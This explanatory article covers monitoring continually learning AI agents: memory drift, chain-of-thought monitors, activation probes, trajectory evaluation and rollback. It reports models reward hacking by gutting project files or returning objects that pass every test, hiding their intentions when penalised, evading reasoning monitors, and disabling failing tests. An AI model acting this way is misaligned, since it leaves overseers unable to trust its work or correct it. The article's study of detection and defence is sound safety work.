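How often to take readings depends on how fast agents drift. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, cites simulations in which agents diverge after about 1,000 interactions, and attributes them to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026). That paper proposes a design for agent memory and supports it with a theorem about drift, but it reports no simulations and doesn't give the 1,000-interaction figure.

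The theorem limits the error that can build up when an agent repeatedly summarises its own notes. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total after T rewrites is at most T × ε. If the agent keeps an unalterable log of what happened and corrects its notes against it every N rewrites, the error stays below about N × ε, plus any error the correction leaves behind. With an ε of 0.001, the limit after 1,000 rewrites is 1 without corrections and about 0.05 with a correction every 50 rewrites.

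These are upper limits, so real agents may drift more slowly. If the errors were random and independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical total after 1,000 rewrites would be nearer 0.03. The theorem also assumes that checking the log repairs nearly all the damage, which is the main assumption an experiment would need to test. Lam and colleagues offer the roughly linear growth of drift as a hypothesis for such experiments.

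They propose to measure drift by converting the notes and the log into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then computing how similar the lists are. This could miss small but important changes. In their example, a user's liking for mildly spicy food gradually becomes a love of very spicy food. The two notes are about the same subject, so they may still score as similar even though the second would lead the agent to order the wrong meal.

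Evidence from longer runs is still limited. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes its material on drift and oversight as more theoretical than empirically settled. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) sets up a farming game for studying drift, in which real AI agents trade with one another and decide how much of their output to share with people. Developers also can't count on users to notice slow drift. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) points out that an assistant may seem more useful and familiar to users as it drifts.

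## Inspecting the reasoning, memory and behaviour of a changing agent

A statistical alarm shows that an agent has changed, but rarely why. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change. Tracking the approval rate would miss this change, even if the new reasons were easier for dishonest applicants to exploit. Inspection can uncover it. If the coding assistant's rewards rise, its written reasoning may show whether it has learned to fix more faults or to hide them, and its notes file may show when it started doing so.

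### Plans in written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second language model can check these steps for signs of reward hacking. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor a more advanced model during training. The monitored model often wrote out its plans openly. In one task, it replaced 19 project files with copies that did nothing, until all the tests passed. The researchers also found two kinds of hack that affected nearly every training environment, and fixed the loopholes by hand.

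When researchers penalised the model for thinking about exploiting loopholes, it learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and kept exploiting the loopholes. Developers can use a monitor's findings to repair a reward, but if they make the monitor's verdicts part of the reward, the model may learn to hide its intentions from the monitor.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) followed a model's reasoning through training in more detail. The researchers trained a Qwen coding model with 14 billion weights on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes, and measured true success with a complete set of tests not used in training. One loophole let the model return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. The table shows how the model's reasoning changed on a sorting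 problem.

| Training step | Solution | Claim in the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Sorts the list | The solution is correct |
| 40 | Uses the loophole | The solution is correct |
| 80 | Uses the loophole | It may not really count |
| 140 | Uses the loophole | It doesn't solve the problem, but the tests will accept it |

All four solutions passed the training tests, so they received the same reward. Across a fixed set of hacked solutions, the share for which the model's reasoning contained an admission that the solution was wrong rose from 11% at step 40 to 74% at step 200. A monitor that flagged only admissions of cheating would have missed most of the early cases.

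The experimenters also asked each checkpoint directly whether a given solution was right, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two language models scored the answers and the chains of thought, and their combined labels agreed with human auditors on 92% of the examples checked. About 32.7% of the understanding of loopholes found through direct questions did not appear in the chain of thought. This may overstate how much a model already understood but left out of its reasoning, because a question about a loophole can prompt it to work the loophole out for the first time.

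The answers still helped predict hacking. Beigi and colleagues scored each checkpoint by how often it showed all three kinds of understanding when asked about hacked solutions. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with low scores hacked 5% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 37% for those with high scores. On average, the score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The team chose that threshold to describe its results, so the 40 steps are not a tested warning time. The questions also concerned loopholes that the experimenters already knew about.

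Preventing a monitor from affecting the agent's reward takes more care if the agent never stops learning. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that monitors collect records through a one-way channel, leave the agent's inputs and rewards alone, and never write findings where the agent can read them. Under these rules, a monitor could not add warnings to the coding assistant's notes file. Showing the warnings to programmers is also risky, because a programmer who deletes an edit after seeing a warning changes the logged reward.

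### Reasoning that reveals less

Transcripts of an agent's reasoning can be essential for investigating an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an independent investigation, said that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hampered it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

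That September, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models, The Stack reports. It did so in the system card, the safety document it published with the model. In the system card passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, monitorability means how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour.

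OpenAI also tested whether models could change their reasoning on instruction. With reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI considers high control undesirable because it makes the visible reasoning less reliable as evidence. In some cases, Astra wrote much less reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it.

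OpenAI says its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. OpenAI also found no sign of codes hidden in the reasoning, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. These findings are reassuring about Astra's conduct, but they don't restore the lost evidence, and monitorability had declined even without the instruction to evade. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

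OpenAI was able to measure Astra's decline before releasing it, but in a continual learner, a similar decline could happen between two updates. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues warn in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026) that a reasoning monitor calibrated at release may raise alarms about work the agent has since learned to do properly, and miss new kinds of failure. Developers can check for this by giving each checkpoint tasks with a known loophole, using hidden tests to identify which solutions exploit it, and recording how many of those the monitor catches.

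### How a probe reads activations

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in them, so it can work even if the model writes nothing about its plans. One common kind takes four steps to build:

1. Collect examples of honest work and of reward hacking, with labels.
2. Run the model on them and record the activations at one layer.
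3. Subtract the average honest activation from the average hacking activation. The result is a direction.
4. Score new work by how far its activations lie along that direction, and flag scores above a threshold.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If activations average (3, 1) for hacks and (1, 1) for honest work, the direction is (2, 0), so the score is the first number. With a threshold of 2, halfway between the averages, the probe flags a session at (2.6, 4).

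Beigi and colleagues fitted such probes to the three kinds of understanding they had measured with questions. On held-out examples, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.86 for judging whether a solution was right, 0.90 for predicting what the tests would accept and 0.85 for reasoning about loopholes. On kinds of loophole left out of the fitting, they reached 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81. These results are strong, but they measure how well the probes predicted the model's answers about a solution, not how many hacks they would catch in live work.

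A further test suggests that the probes had found something the model used. Removing all three directions from the model's activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. The removal also caused more ordinary failures on the training problems, so Beigi and colleagues don't offer it as a clean remedy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) also finds that simple probes make reward hacking easy to monitor, but leaves tests on models trained to deceive to future work.

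### Whether a probe survives new weights

A probe depends on where a model's current weights place its activations. Suppose a probe reads only the first coordinate, and an update moves the average for hacks from (3, 1) to (1, 3) while leaving honest work at (1, 1). The old probe now gives both an average score of 1 and flags neither. The two averages are as far apart as before, but detecting the difference requires a new probe.

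The evidence on real models is incomplete. Beigi and colleagues fitted their probes at step 200 and applied them to earlier checkpoints, where the signals appeared well before sustained hacking. This shows that some directions stay meaningful as weights change. But a developer at step 100 would not have the step-200 examples, so they would need a probe fitted by then to work on later weights.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) comes closer to this by testing a monitor on model weights that weren't used to train it. It trains the monitor on two fine-tuned versions of a model, one fine-tuned only on harmless examples and the other only on reward-hacking examples, then tests it on versions fine-tuned on mixtures containing 5% to 90% hacking. But each version comes from a separate fine-tuning run, whereas a continual learner goes through a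 long series of updates that build on each other.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that a monitor's accuracy before a model's training was a poor guide to its accuracy during that training. In one experiment, a small Qwen model learned to raise its reward for writing biographies by inventing facts. A probe caught 68% of the hacks in the data it was trained on but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned. The probe's outputs affected the model's training, so part of the drop may have come from the model adapting to the probe.

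In February 2026, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* listed probes among the methods that might still work, because they can match language-model classifiers at a fraction of the cost. It noted that nobody had yet applied them to continual learning, and no test on a continual learner is known to have been done since. Until then, developers would have to run labelled examples through every new checkpoint and refit the probe when its AUROC falls. This would keep the probe working on known hacks but wouldn't show whether it detects new ones.

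### Memory that people can read

People can read, correct or delete a lesson that an agent stores as text, but they can't do this directly with a change to its weights. They can also test a stored lesson's effect by running the same task with and without it.

Readable memory helps only if someone reads it. An assistant that adds 40 lines a day writes 14,600 in a year. At ten seconds a line, reading the whole file takes about 40 hours, but reading each day's changes takes less than seven minutes. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) proposes automating part of this work by estimating how each edit to an agent's skill files (written instructions for particular tasks) changes its behaviour. The paper validates the method for only one trait, the tendency to seek data, on 63 public skills.

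Someone who reads notes one at a time can also miss their combined effect. "Keep patches short", "reviewers are busy" and "don't raise known issues again" are each reasonable, but together they could lead the assistant to hide faults. Errors do more harm when copies of an agent share notes, because a false conclusion saved by one copy reaches all the others.

The main objection to relying on text is that it may not be enough. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that open-ended continual learning is impossible without weight updates. A notes file can record that a library has changed, but a skill that takes thousands of attempts to acquire is much harder to write down. The available evidence supports part of this objection. Biddulph and Carroll developed a method in which a language model turns rewards into written instructions instead of weight changes. They acknowledge that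 it doesn't match reinforcement learning on weights and that one prompt may not hold every useful strategy.

Some useful agents may not need changing weights. An assistant that learns a team's conventions, for example, may never need open-ended learning in Byrnes's sense. Developers can also keep preferences and facts in text and update weights only for skills that text can't capture. Text seems the better default wherever it performs well enough, because mistakes in text are much easier to find and undo.

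### Trajectories instead of snapshots

An agent's reasoning, activations and memory show its condition at one moment. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that developers should evaluate its trajectory, meaning how its abilities and tendencies change as it learns. Thorough testing after every update would be ideal but is infeasible for general-purpose agents that learn separately for each user. Their proposal has two parts.

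Before release, developers put copies of the agent in a sandbox and give them long, varied sequences of tasks. At regular intervals they pause learning, test each copy, and then resume learning. The tests show how different experiences can change the agent's behaviour. Developers then use the results to train a monitor that forecasts the agent's later behaviour from its current state and upcoming inputs. After release, the monitor should warn developers if an agent is heading towards harmful behaviour or becoming harder to predict.

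*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests what to vary in such histories, including the order of events, pauses between sessions and memory settings. One useful test is whether the agent grows more certain about a question that remains unresolved. Simulated users can help with this test, but their simulated trust or distress is not evidence of how real people would react.

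Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles to their plan. First, small differences may grow quickly, as they do in weather. If a difference between two agents doubled every week, a gap of 0.001 would exceed 1 after ten weeks, and measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about three weeks. Second, agents may settle into different stable habits. One reviewer's early reactions might lead an assistant to permanently prefer patches, while an identical assistant elsewhere comes to prefer rewrites.

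Developers can demonstrate either problem with a few runs, but can't rule it out that way. If one in a hundred typical histories led to harmful habits, a test of 100 simulated histories would have a 37% chance of missing the problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard the severity of these obstacles as an open empirical question. They want developers to begin with today's agents and to prefer learning methods whose long-term effects are easier to predict. The paper reports no trial of its proposal.

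### The same tasks for old and new

Developers can make a more immediate comparison with a frozen checkpoint of the agent. The distance from the checkpoint measures how much the agent has changed, and giving both versions the same tasks shows what it now does differently. Using the same tasks also lets developers distinguish a change in the agent from a change in its work, which they can't do from live logs if users have started bringing harder problems.

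Suppose both versions of the assistant attempt the same 200 tasks in copies of the firm's code. In 12 tasks only the new version disables a failing test, and in 2 only the old version does. If both versions were equally likely to do this, a split at least this lopsided against the new version would occur about 0.6% of the time. The developer can read those 14 pairs of sessions to see what changed.

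Running the agent with its old and new weights, each with and without the accumulated notes, helps locate the cause. If the agent also disables tests with the old weights and the notes, the notes are enough to produce the habit. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns that an agent may adapt to evaluations it meets repeatedly, so all these runs need learning switched off. A difference between versions is not always a fault, since the frozen version may fail only because it has never seen a new library.

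An agent's memory is the hardest part to reproduce before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that developers may be able to generate a memory as large as a real one, but not the chains of cause and effect that form over months of use. For example, a note from March may lead the assistant to favour patches, the patches shape the code, and the state of the code prompts another note in June. Developers can instead copy a deployed agent's real memory into a test, but only after those months have passed, and repeating full audits throughout deployment is expensive.

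### After an alarm

Developers need to decide in advance which findings will stop the agent from learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose circuit-breakers that pause or roll back learning when monitors detect a loss of predictability. After an alarm, the response has three parts:

1. Stop updates. The developer freezes the weights and makes the notes read-only. If the agent could cause immediate harm, it stops working too.
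2. Quarantine recent data. Rewards, sessions and notes from the suspect period stay out of training, but the developer keeps them to find the cause.
3. Roll back. The developer restores the weights and notes together, since old weights that read new notes may repeat the behaviour.

It is still unclear whether alarms will come early enough. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how to validate AI agents, lists as an open question which monitors can detect drift before small deviations compound into unsafe outcomes. The CUSUM alarm described earlier took 8.4 readings on average to detect a modest drop in coverage, so the latest checkpoint before such an alarm would usually already be affected.

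A model may already understand the loopholes in its reward at a checkpoint where it still behaves well. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the model's answers to direct questions showed substantial understanding of the loopholes by step 140, and sustained hacking began around step 164. If a developer had then returned to step 140 and continued training with the same faulty reward, sustained hacking would have resumed after only about 24 steps.

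Repairing the reward may not remove what the model learned from the faulty one. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to the correct reward. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the score from direct questions hardly changed. When they restored the faulty reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A checkpoint saved while hacking was low would have passed a test that only counted hacks.

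Developers therefore need more than one kind of evidence, such as direct questions, probes and audits of old rewards, to date the start of the problem. A binary search through the saved checkpoints can reduce the number of tests. With one checkpoint every five hours, two weeks produce about 67 checkpoints, and seven tests are enough to find the first affected one, provided that the test detects the problem in that checkpoint and every later one. In a quiet period like the one in this experiment, the test would miss the problem, which could lead the developer to restore an affected version. Going back further is safer, but it discards more of what the agent has usefully learned, and even the oldest checkpoint may be affected if the same faulty reward helped train it before release.
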